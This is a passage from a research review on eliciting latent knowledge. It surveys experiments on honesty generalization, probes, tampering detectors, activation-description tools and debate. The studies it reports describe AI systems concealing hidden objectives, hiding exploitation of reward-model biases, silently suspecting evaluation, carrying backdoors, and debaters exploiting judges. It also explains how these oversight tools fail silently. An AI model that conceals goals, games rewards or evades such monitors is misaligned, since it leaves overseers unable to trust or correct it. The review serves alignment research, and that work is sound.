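| Model uses the knowledge to predict text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overseers train it to answer accurately | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bilingual speakers score its answers | Yes | Yes | Yes, after training |

Tone is a good example of implicit knowledge. A model needs some grasp of it to predict French text, because an angry speaker and a sad one say different things next. But the text need not state the tone, and the cues are often spread across many word choices, as with the subtext in Barnes's debates. The model learns about tone in ordinary training, so nobody has to plant the knowledge. People who speak both languages can provide correct answers about tone to check the model against, and the researchers only have to keep those answers out of training.

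Christiano wanted areas where the model already knows enough to answer the new questions, so that a wrong answer would suggest it failed to report what it knows. Comparing the model's accuracy on tone and grammar would not be a fair test, because one may be harder. He suggested comparing two models on the same subject, only one of which had been trained on that subject.

He also wanted only three to five categories, although machine learning usually generalizes better from a thousand. He reasoned that real overseers would face a few large jumps, from questions people answer quickly, to those that need careful thought, to those that need very thorough analysis, to those people never get right.

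Christiano guessed that training on two categories and testing on the third would fail. He was more hopeful about also training the model to give plausible answers about tone. English speakers can tell that "*en colère* means 'angry'" doesn't answer a question about the speaker's mood, and they can check whether several answers about one sentence agree. After this training, a model would either tell the truth or make things up very convincingly. Because the model already has to be accurate about grammar and definitions, telling the truth about everything might be the easiest policy to learn.

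His biggest worry about the design was that the model would have read many honest discussions of French in English and very few convincing fabrications. It might do well for that reason, and that success might not extend to subjects that no human understands. A model that plays Go or StarCraft and learns to answer questions about the game would be a stricter test, especially if it had never read anything about the game.

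### What a failure would show

In the discussion under the post, Jonathan Uesato very roughly estimated the chance of a negative result at above 80% (*All of Jonathan Uesato's Comments + Replies*). Christiano thought a strong positive result had perhaps a 50% chance.

Uesato and Christiano were partly using different standards. Uesato expected the model to answer questions about tone well enough to impress many people, but to give plausible but wrong answers more often than a model trained directly on tone. He would still count this as a failure if the model had the knowledge to do better, and thought it would be irresponsible to rely on such a model for important decisions. Christiano's standard was also high, since he wanted answers that reflect everything the system knows.

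Uesato distinguished optimism about generalization, the hope that honesty on easy questions will spread to hard ones, from optimism about scalable oversight, the hope that tools such as debate will leave few questions that people cannot judge. He and Christiano agreed that a negative result would count against the first but not the second. Likewise, success in the hidden-story debates is no evidence that a model will be honest when there is no debate. Christiano saw a way to combine the two approaches by using facts that a model reports honestly as material for debates about harder questions.

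Uesato and Christiano disagreed about training for plausibility. Uesato thought it would mostly make the remaining errors harder to spot, and gave it less than a 1% chance of working by itself. Christiano replied that nobody had seriously tried. He argued that each new check removes some ways of being wrong, and that an answer that survives any investigation a person can think of takes a lot of work to fake. Both arguments are reasonable, but Christiano's is weaker for the SmartVault, where a human simulator can already give a coherent account.

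Another commenter pointed out that training on correct answers about tone also teaches a model what people mean by tone, so some difference between the two models is inevitable. Suppose one model gives coherent but wrong answers 10% of the time and the other 17%. Christiano said he would tentatively call that a negative result, but he would want to see whether the difference shrinks in larger models and what the extra errors look like.

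### From admitting mistakes to admitting secret objectives

*GENIES* (2023), an early benchmark on extending oversight to areas that are hard to measure, contains 69 cases in which the test data differ from the training data. Later studies have looked at honesty itself.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes on school-level questions. They wrote 385 questions and used each twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. After each answer, the user asks whether it was true, and the assistant replies honestly. None of the resulting 770 short examples mentions hidden objectives or secrecy.

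The researchers then gave the model tasks of 20 to 150 turns. Its instructions contained an ordinary job, such as booking flights for visitors to a conference, and a hidden objective that it was told to keep strictly confidential, such as booking only with American Airlines despite far higher prices. Afterwards an interrogator asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

When they had a hidden objective, the untrained model always denied it and the trained model nearly always admitted it. When the trained model had no hidden objective, it falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of cases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives caught with the share of admissions that were true, was 0.98, against 0 for the untrained model. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. On three of the four tasks, that share did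 not change when the researchers gave the model an innocent cover story to use.

This does test whether honesty extends to new questions. The training and test questions have little in common, and the overseer could not have worked out the answers from the evidence, since another model given the task records caught almost nothing. So a reporter that gives only the answers its overseer would believe should have failed.

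However, the hidden objective was written in the prompt in plain English. The model could have quoted it, so the training had to change only its willingness to do that. Li and colleagues also found that the model admits what it was told to do whether or not it succeeded. It did less well on questions about harm, and opening with a free-form question led to more denials than opening with a multiple-choice one.

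*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes related work at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after their main answer and rewarded them for honesty in it, regardless of how well they did the task. Anthropic found that training a model to be more honest in ordinary chat can improve its reports about itself. *Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in an add-on that is switched off while the main model works, so that training the reporter cannot change the main model's behaviour.

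### A stricter evaluator than any in training

A different approach keeps the kind of question the same but withholds a kind of evaluator from training. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to every training prompt. When the model is in use, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any described in training. They present the method partly as a response to ELK that draws on what the model knows about an ideal evaluator.

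In the arithmetic experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was shown a one-digit sum and a user's answer, and said whether the answer was correct. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing, where *s* was how suggestible the evaluator was. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. In the test, the prompt described an evaluator with no suggestibility.

| Training | Wrongly agrees with the user | Accuracy |
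|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions assigned at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages in the last row combine two different outcomes, because the model learned to use the description in six of the nine training runs and went on agreeing with users in the other three.

The model also had to extrapolate less than the set-up suggests. Correcting the user earned more reward than agreeing whenever *s* was below 1, so the model had already been trained to answer honestly for evaluators with *s* between 0.5 and 1 and only had to continue in the same direction.

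In the other experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on political writing with four slants, each labelled, and then asked for writing under a new label, "UNBIASED". Its responses were even-handed 64.8% of the time, against 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model, before any of this training, scored 82.0%, so the method recovered a little under half of the even-handedness lost when training without labels.

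For the SmartVault, the corresponding label would describe an evaluator who always knows where the diamond is. A model that applied the label as intended would give the right answers. But no training example shows what such an evaluator would say about footage that fools everyone, so the model could just as well treat the label as describing a very careful person watching the screen. Harris and colleagues did not test anything like this, since their model could do the sums and a person could check them.

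### Which private-fact designs test this

To test whether honesty extends to new questions, researchers have to train a model to report some facts and then score its reports on others, rather than just question a fixed model.

| Experiment | What the training taught | What the test scored | Does it test whether honesty extends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-story debate (Khan and colleagues) | Nothing specific to reporting | The judge's choice of answer | No |
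| Secret-keeping models (Cywiński and colleagues) | Denying the secret | The auditor's guess | No |
| Admitting mistakes (Li and colleagues) | Admitting wrong answers to school questions | Admitting hidden objectives | Yes, for facts in the prompt |
| Learned decision weights (Plunkett) | Reporting weights accurately | Reports about other decisions | Yes, for weights the model had to learn |
| Described evaluators (Harris and colleagues) | Matching the evaluator in the prompt | Answers for a stricter evaluator | Partly, because the questions stay the same |
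| French tone (Christiano's proposal) | Accurate answers on grammar and definitions | Answers about tone | Yes |

Debaters trained by self-play belong with the first two rows. They are rewarded for winning, and the test measures the judge's accuracy on the same kind of question they were trained on.

Of the completed experiments, Plunkett's is the closest to Christiano's proposal because the model had no text to quote, although its attributes already had human names.

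Researchers could adapt the older designs fairly easily. They could train a model to admit some of its secrets and then ask about the rest. In designs with a hidden story, they could train the model on questions that the overseer can settle from a few visible pages, then test it on questions that depend on the remaining pages. The most useful test questions are those where the visible pages point to the wrong answer, because a model that reports what its overseer would believe would get them wrong.

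## Reading knowledge from a model's internal activity

All of these designs depend on the model's own answers. An overseer could instead read the model's internal activity, which would be especially useful for implicit knowledge. But someone still has to work out which part of the activity represents "the diamond is gone", and then show that they found the right part.

### Looking for truth without labels

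Training a probe usually takes labelled examples, so people's labelling mistakes can mislead a probe just as they can mislead a reporter. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for something inside the model that behaves as a belief should.

Take the question "Are cats mammals?" The researchers make two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and record the model's activity on each. They subtract the average activity for each ending, so that the difference between the two words does not swamp everything else. A probe then gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", and training minimizes

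loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term keeps the probe from assigning every statement a probability of 50%. Burns and colleagues expected that few features of a language model besides its knowledge would fit this pattern. On ten datasets, the method was more accurate than asking the model directly.

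*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions fits the pattern equally well. Let *h* be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A probe that sets *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* makes both terms zero on every question, although it has nothing to do with truth. If training finds the truth instead, the loss is not the reason, though the proof doesn't show that training would find a probe like this one.

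Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds by adding either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes were supposed to learn whether each review was positive. With the extra word, their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

The next experiment is closer to the SmartVault scenario. Each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion, attributed to a character called Alice, on whether the review was positive. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion and largely ignored the review. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's general outlook without giving her answers, and on questions about companies almost half of the probes still learned to predict her opinion. Probes that predict Alice's opinion act as human simulators on a small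 scale. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing what a model knows from what a simulated character would think.

The method failed because something else was more prominent, not because the knowledge was hard to reach, since models can easily state whether a film review is positive.

### Unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods under conditions that real overseers are likely to face. Some methods used no labels, and others used labels only for a much easier task, such as picking the larger of two numbers.

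On school mathematics problems, adding a character who agreed with one of the two solutions lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suspect that the size of the drop depends on how prominent the distraction is to the model. Nearly every method sorted a set of politicians' statements by political leaning, even when the prompt was about whether the statements were factually correct.

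Earlier tests also tended to have equal numbers of true and false examples, which an overseer looking for rare misbehaviour would not have. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious, and scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, only the probe trained on comparing numbers, which never used those examples, exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters and 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

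On the mathematics problems, two unsupervised methods did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as they did with a balanced mix, which surprised the researchers. They did clearly worse when every training solution was right.

The last test mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements that have no correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the politics. Some methods ranked the mathematical answers well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but all gave similarly confident scores to the political claims. Combining several probes, or combining unsupervised training with easy labels, sometimes helped, but not reliably.

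The researchers discovered the failures because people knew the answers to all the scored questions. An overseer using the same methods on questions nobody can check would get scores that looked normal. Canavan and colleagues call these failures silent. A method that fails to track ordinary facts when a character voices an opinion is a poor candidate for finding knowledge that nobody can put into words.

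### Models that err when "Bob" is in the prompt

Labels on easy questions may still be enough if what the probe learns carries over to hard ones. To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of two-option questions, which made 96 "quirky" models. The training answer is correct when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and follows a fixed mistaken rule when it contains "Bob". For example, if the question is whether a city is in the Northern hemisphere, the "Bob" answer is yes if the city is east of Greenwich. In the addition set, a sum counts as correct for "Bob" only if its first digit is one too high.

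The researchers also ranked the questions by difficulty, using measures such as the size of the numbers or the population of the city. They trained probes on Alice's answers to the easiest quarter and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt.

This reproduces the ambiguity that the SmartVault's owners face. On Alice's easy questions, the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe could learn either. On Bob's questions they differ, and the probe's scores show which one it learned.

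Mallen and colleagues measured how far each probe got from Bob's level of performance to Alice's:

gap recovered = (*A*(probe) − *A*(Bob)) / (*A*(Alice) − *A*(Bob)),

where each *A* is an AUROC for telling true statements from false ones. *A*(Bob) comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and *A*(Alice) from one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. On hard questions these were 0.53 and 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, which recovers 75% of the gap on the unrounded figures. When the training questions were not limited to easy ones, the best probe recovered 89%.

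| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions, without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best supervised probe | 75% | not applicable |
| Contrast-consistent search | 54% | 15% |
| Direction of greatest variation between paired answers | 54% | 36% |

The unsupervised methods did worse when the researchers gave them all the data, including Bob's, even though their supposed advantage was that they could use unlabelled data. They were also fragile. On one model, they recovered almost nothing when the wording of the prompts varied, while the best supervised probe still recovered 83%. But they seldom learned to follow the model's output instead of the truth.

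The supervised probes' results depended a lot on which layer of the model they read. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked whatever the model was about to say. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as at its best layer, judged only on the kind of questions it was trained on. An overseer could apply this rule without knowing the answers to any of the hard questions. But the researchers adopted it partly because they had seen how each layer did on Bob's questions, so it needs testing on models that weren't used to choose it.

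The knowledge these models withhold is easy to access, because changing "Bob" to "Alice" gets them to state it. The results are still interesting because the models could have answered as Bob without computing the truth, just as a secret-keeping model can refuse a question without retrieving its secret. Bob's rule for hemispheres requires only the longitude, and his rule for whether one sentence contradicts another requires only spotting words such as "not". Yet the best probe recovered 92% of the gap on hemispheres and 86% on contradictions, so the models were apparently computing the right answer anyway. The same fine-tuning rewarded correct answers whenever Alice appeared, which may have encouraged this.

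Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that learns what the model's activity normally looks like on Alice's easy questions and flags anything unusual. Without training on examples of false answers, it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. It also scored between 0.69 and 0.90 on three sets where the models behaved much the same for both names, so it may have been partly detecting the name.

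### Predicting measurements that someone has faked

Unlike the SmartVault's predictor, quirky models get a cue about whose answers to give and are trained on data that includes the truth. The closest equivalent to the SmartVault that has been built is the Python vault in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, where a program may remove the diamond and alter the three measurements meant to reveal its absence. The researchers trained a small code model (350 million parameters) to predict the measurements, as the SmartVault's predictor forecasts footage. It predicted individual measurements with an AUROC of 0.97. They then tried to turn it into a detector that separates real successes from fakes.

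Nobody trained the true answers into this model, which is an advantage for studying implicit knowledge, though Mallen and colleagues consider it a drawback. If the model tracks the diamond, it does so because that helps it predict the measurements. When the researchers trained a probe with the true labels, it easily separated real from fake, so the model's internal activity contains the information.

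The most promising technique uses failed attempts at tampering. If a robber swaps the diamond for glass that shines as brightly but is too soft, the measurements disagree. The researchers train a probe to recognize programs with conflicting measurements, then check whether it also reacts to successful fakes, where all the measurements agree. Another technique removes the direction that tracks "all measurements look good" from the model's activity, then trains a probe on trusted programs in the hope that it will learn to detect the diamond itself instead.

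On the vault, four techniques beat the simple baselines, though *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to the probe with true labels. Three other datasets were harder:

- In stories about an AI that must earn a profit or fool its auditor, the probe for conflicting measurements did best but remained far from the ceiling.
- In an artificial task about edited texts, it improved on the baselines by less.
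- For programs that pass their tests despite being wrong, no technique beat the simplest baselines.

The last two datasets contain no botched attempts that leave strong evidence, which may be why the techniques did poorly. None of the experiments involved a system trying to evade the detector.

These datasets also differ in the knowledge they test. The answer key for the stories comes from asking GPT-4 whether the money is really in the account, so the truth is necessarily something a model can say. In the vault, the model only predicts measurements, so any knowledge it has about the diamond is latent. Nobody planted that knowledge or trained the model to report it, although it fits a human concept exactly.

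An appendix gives an example of implicit knowledge that the approach would miss. In the example, AI systems doing alignment research have strong intuitions that they cannot explain to people, and people can recognize good research only once the whole problem is solved. Even a perfect tampering detector would not reveal that the systems were holding back their best ideas, because short-term measurements would look the same either way.

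### Turning internal activity into text

A probe can only answer the question it was trained on, but the activation oracles that did best on the secret word in 2025 will answer any question in English about another model's activity. To train an oracle, researchers need activity whose contents they already know, usually because a prompt put them there. Using the oracle on other activity relies on the kind of generalization that ELK calls into question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10% in either direction, and that the oracles also made up confident answers.

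Natural language autoencoders don't need known contents. As Anthropic explains, nobody can check a description of a model's activity directly, because nobody knows what the activity encodes. So the researchers check whether the description is good enough to rebuild it. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns the activity *h* into a text *z*. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only *z* and tries to recover *h*. Training reduces the average of

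‖*h* − reconstruction(*z*)‖²,

the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version. The finished systems captured 60–80% of the variation in the activity. Nothing in this formula requires *z* to be true or even readable. To keep the descriptions in English, the researchers first train both copies on notes in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a given passage.

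An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions of its internal activity suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user was a Russian speaker, before the message mentioned vodka or gave any other obvious hint. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. The model had drawn a mistaken conclusion from faint cues without stating it, which is close to implicit knowledge, although it could have been stated in ordinary words.

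The descriptions also contain many false claims, and the rate of false claims hardly changes during training. For example, the description for a passage about Korean historical records might name a chronicle the passage never mentions. Claims about broad themes are more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recur at several nearby points in the text are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish this only for claims about the text the model was reading, because they could check those against the text itself. They had nothing to check claims about what the model was thinking against.

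### Why a private fact is a useful control

A description of a target model's internal activity can be true even if the describing model did not get it from that activity. The describing model may have guessed it from the text that the target was reading, or may have already known it. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a describing model could do well on common tests without any access to the target's activity, and that descriptions often reflected what the describing model knew instead of what the target knew. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say that a language model given the full text would probably score highly on their own tests with known answers.

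A test that uses a private fact can rule out both explanations. For example, one copy of a model could be trained to keep the word "gold" secret and another to keep "moon" secret, with both refusing a direct question in the same words. The text is then identical, and a describing model trained on neither copy has no way to tell from its own training which word belongs to which. If it names the right word for each copy more often than chance, it must have got the word from that copy's internal activity. The activation oracles scored only 21% on the secret word, but this is fairly good evidence of this kind because their training included no activity from fine-tuned models.

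The best-known success of natural language autoencoders lacks this control. The researchers applied them to a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study lists 52 biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model had learned to exploit most of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An AI auditor using the autoencoder could discover, without seeing the training data, that the model knew it was exploiting known biases. Auditors with sparse autoencoders trained on the same general text did no better than auditors without them.

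However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under audit, so its own weights may have contained knowledge of the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that its starting weights carried implicit knowledge of the documents. The result therefore cannot show that the secret was in the activity the verbalizer was reading, though an auditor may not mind, since the tool revealed the secret either way. Starting the verbalizer from an ordinary copy of Haiku would help settle this. The documents also described the biases in plain English, so the secret was withheld knowledge.

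When researchers have no answer key, they can still test whether a reading changes as it should. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know when Claude Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested but doesn't say so. They couldn't check its suspicions directly, so they varied things that should affect them. They compared tests with real use, rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and pushed the model's internal activity towards or away from the idea of being tested. Each time, mentions of testing in the tool's descriptions of that activity rose or fell as expected. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any. This is decent evidence that the tool tracks something real. It doesn't show how strongly the model suspected a test in any one case, and the method works only if people can predict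 what should change the reading.

Some knowledge may not be expressible at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes their behaviour. Such a model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other tools can detect it. The Jacobian lens, another 2026 tool, uses a single linear map to read out concepts from a model's middle layers, without producing free text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though its output is still a list of words.

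Anthropic depends on such tools more than it used to. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitoring their internal activity is more urgent. Anthropic runs monitors in production that are based on tools that translate this activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

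### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The knowledge in all of these tests came from human text or from rules that people wrote. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became far stronger than any person. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) searched its internal activity for concepts that human players lack.

The researchers had no list of such concepts to search for, so they used AlphaZero's own choices. AlphaZero evaluates many continuations from a given position. The researchers looked for directions in its internal activity that separated the continuations it rated higher from those it rated lower, and treated each direction as a possible concept. They then dropped the concepts that resembled patterns in human play and those they could not teach to another network by showing it example positions.

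In the final test, four top grandmasters each solved a set of positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. They received no verbal definitions of the concepts because none existed. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the new positions than they had in the first set.

The study had only four players. Some of their gain may come from getting used to AlphaZero's style, and the figures cannot show whether a player grasped the same concept the researchers found. The researchers also showed the grandmasters only concepts that another network had been able to learn, which made success more likely. The experiment is still the best evidence here that people can learn something from a model's internal activity that no human text contained. The researchers did not need a written answer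 key because they could check the players' moves against AlphaZero's, which are trustworthy because the rules of chess decide who wins.

The grandmasters learned to use an unfamiliar concept, whereas ELK requires connecting a model's knowledge to a question people can already ask. Chess players also get feedback, since one who misunderstands AlphaZero's idea will eventually lose games. The SmartVault's owners have no such check, because the footage shows a diamond on its pedestal whether or not they read the predictor correctly.

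## Which results carry over to other kinds of knowledge gap

Debate has done best when researchers hid a story from the judge, and elicitation has done best on secrets that researchers trained into a model. Two sets of experiments test how far these results extend. In one, researchers let the judge see everything the debaters could see. In the other, they tried to elicit facts that commercial models already conceal.

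### Debate without a hidden text

Almost any relevant passage helps a judge who can't see the story, but when the judge can see everything, debate has to improve on the answer the judge could have given alone. Khan and colleagues therefore compare debate with consultancy when the debaters have privileged information, and with the judge's own accuracy when the debaters are simply a stronger model.

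Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of test in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated before four model judges, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Three of the nine tasks hid an article from the judge. The other six hid nothing, and their subjects included mathematics, logic, general knowledge and questions about images. One set of very hard science questions was used both with and without an article that explained the answer.

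Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. When the article was hidden from the judges, three of the four were also more accurate after a debate than when they answered alone. All four did best when they read the article, so debate was a poor substitute for access to the text, even for a weak judge.

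Without a hidden article, debate lost most of its advantage over the judge answering alone. On the text-only tasks, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly (*p* = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro (*p* = 0.1), and made the other two judges less accurate. The researchers put little weight on those two because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was only as capable as the debaters it judged. More persuasive debaters also improved accuracy less than in Khan and colleagues' study.

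One advantage of having an opponent carried over to text-only questions with nothing hidden. In a variant where the stronger model chooses its own answer, it chose correctly on 84% of these questions. A lone consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. With an opponent present, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice, though they also rejected more right ones. An overseer who mainly wants to avoid endorsing a confident mistake might accept that tradeoff.

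Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sums up the result by saying that debate did not significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly once the information gap was gone. It still makes debate the main focus of the company's planned oversight work, largely because of debate's theoretical properties.

### Gaps in knowledge and gaps in ability

When Khan and colleagues published their results, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that hidden-text debate in effect assumes AIs and judges are equally smart and differ only in what they know. He suggested a more natural test with physics questions, a notably weaker judge, and the judge's own answers as the baseline. He did not consider the failures without a hidden text strong evidence against debate, because he thought weak judge models could not follow the arguments and the strongest were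 too close to the debaters in ability for much of an effect to show.

Dan Valentine, a co-author of the study, agreed that debate needed testing in other areas. The team had first tried debates in which the judge had the same information as the debaters, but these were unsuccessful, and after a few weeks the team switched to hiding the story from the judge. Valentine did not consider this strong evidence, and thought hidden information was a good set-up for the time being. He suggested that once GPT-5 existed, someone should run debates with nothing hidden and GPT-4 as judge, on tasks where GPT-5 alone did much better than GPT-4. If debate did not improve GPT-4's answers there, he would change his mind and count the result against debate.

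*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* comes fairly close to running this test with newer models. The judge sees a programming problem or a visual puzzle with a stronger model's answer, and decides whether the answer is right. The same stronger model also plays a critic, which may agree or disagree with the answer. The gap in ability is large on the puzzles, which come from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of them alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

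Adding a critic raised this judge's score by 14.0 points over consultancy. The score weights the judge's performance on right and wrong answers equally. Claude Opus 4.5, judging the newer Opus 4.6 on the same puzzles, gained 15.7 points. On programming problems, one pair of Qwen models gained 14.0 points, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt, and two other pairs gained nothing.

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic had no real advantage and the judge mostly summarized the critic's opinion. Without a critic, one of those judges did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31%. The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairs, so the experiment cannot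 show which matters more. Both may also reflect how capable the models are.

These results partly answer Greenblatt's objection, because they show that debate can help across a gap in reasoning as well as a gap in knowledge. The critic could point to an input on which a program fails, or to an example that contradicts the proposed rule for a puzzle. The judge could check either one without solving the whole problem, just as it can check a quotation in a story debate. One critique was enough, since in the pairs that gained, the judge reached the same verdict with or without rebuttals 94–99% of the time.

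The paper leaves open whether this would work for tasks such as designing an experiment, where evidence of a flaw may be scattered or hard to produce. A critic with good judgement but no checkable objection could offer the judge only its opinion. The judges that relied on a critic's opinion gained nothing from it.

### People gain more than models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their advantage came from what they had learned in training, since they had no hidden document or verified quotations.

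Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (*p* = 0.028). In consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The 507 people were divided among five conditions, and the rise comes only from the condition in which individuals judged a debate on the same claim they were asked about beforehand.

This group also started about ten points below the others, and some of its gain may have come from people who had guessed badly the first time and guessed again. Another group, whose members read a debate before discussing it together, provides a check. It rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion, but the rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The benefit is probably real but modest, and about four in ten people in each group were still wrong after the debate.

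Model judges that had been given no false belief already knew most of the answers. The table compares some of them with the judges in Khan and colleagues' hidden-story study:

| Judge | Hidden text? | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, story questions | Yes | 60% | 88% |
| Models, story questions | Yes | 48% | 76% |
| People, science and technology | No | 41% | 58% |
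| GPT-5.2 | No | 85% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | No | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | No | 72% | 48% |

Among the four named models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. GPT-4o's result is inconclusive for Valentine, because a judge that is right 86% of the time can gain little from a stronger model.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change an existing belief. This would explain why people gained more than models, and why stories hidden from the judge produce the largest gains. The suggestion does not explain the puzzle results, where the judge had all the information and still benefited from a critic.

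With human judges, some of debate's benefit remains when the debaters argue from memory instead of quoting a text. This is encouraging because a debater defending the wrong claim could invent evidence, and the judge had no verified quotations to expose it. But the questions were simple, experts had not checked the answer key, and both debaters came from a model whose training favours honesty.

None of the studies in this comparison trained models to win debates, which is how debate is meant to be used, but other studies have begun to. According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, training debaters against a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. A 2026 study by Kenton and others found that debate training reduced reward hacking, where a model earns high scores in ways its developers did not intend.

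### Secrets that no experimenter planted

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* studies models whose developers had already trained them to conceal things, rather than models with secrets planted for an experiment. Models from several Chinese companies often refuse to discuss politically sensitive topics, evade questions about them or make false claims, including about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

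Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues generated 960 questions on 12 such topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3 32B answered least accurately. They tuned their methods on ten of these and tested them on the other 90. The answer key has more than 1,500 facts that GPT-4.1 mini gave repeatedly when asked the same questions and that a second model verified.

The researchers had not put these facts into the models, so they had to infer that the models knew them. Part of their evidence is that a model sometimes correctly answers a question it usually answers with false claims. The rest comes from the elicitation methods, none of which used material about the censored topics. Over ten attempts at each question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smaller of their two main models, gave 26% of the facts. After training on unrelated examples of honesty, it gave 73%, and the additional facts must have come from the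 model itself.

This is good evidence about the facts that appeared. The model may still be concealing the other 27%, or it may never have learned them, and the researchers have no independent way to tell. When researchers train a secret into a model, they can check that the model uses it on other tasks.

Some methods that had worked on secret-keeping models worked again. Writing the beginning of the model's reply brought out more true facts, as did having the model continue an ordinary document instead of a chat, and filling the prompt with 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions. But having the model continue the user's side of the conversation, which had been among the best methods for planted secrets, made both Qwen models less honest than they were with no intervention. Sparse autoencoders did not help much either, and most of their features reflected words already in the text. An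 overseer therefore cannot assume that the best method for a planted secret will also be the best for a natural one.

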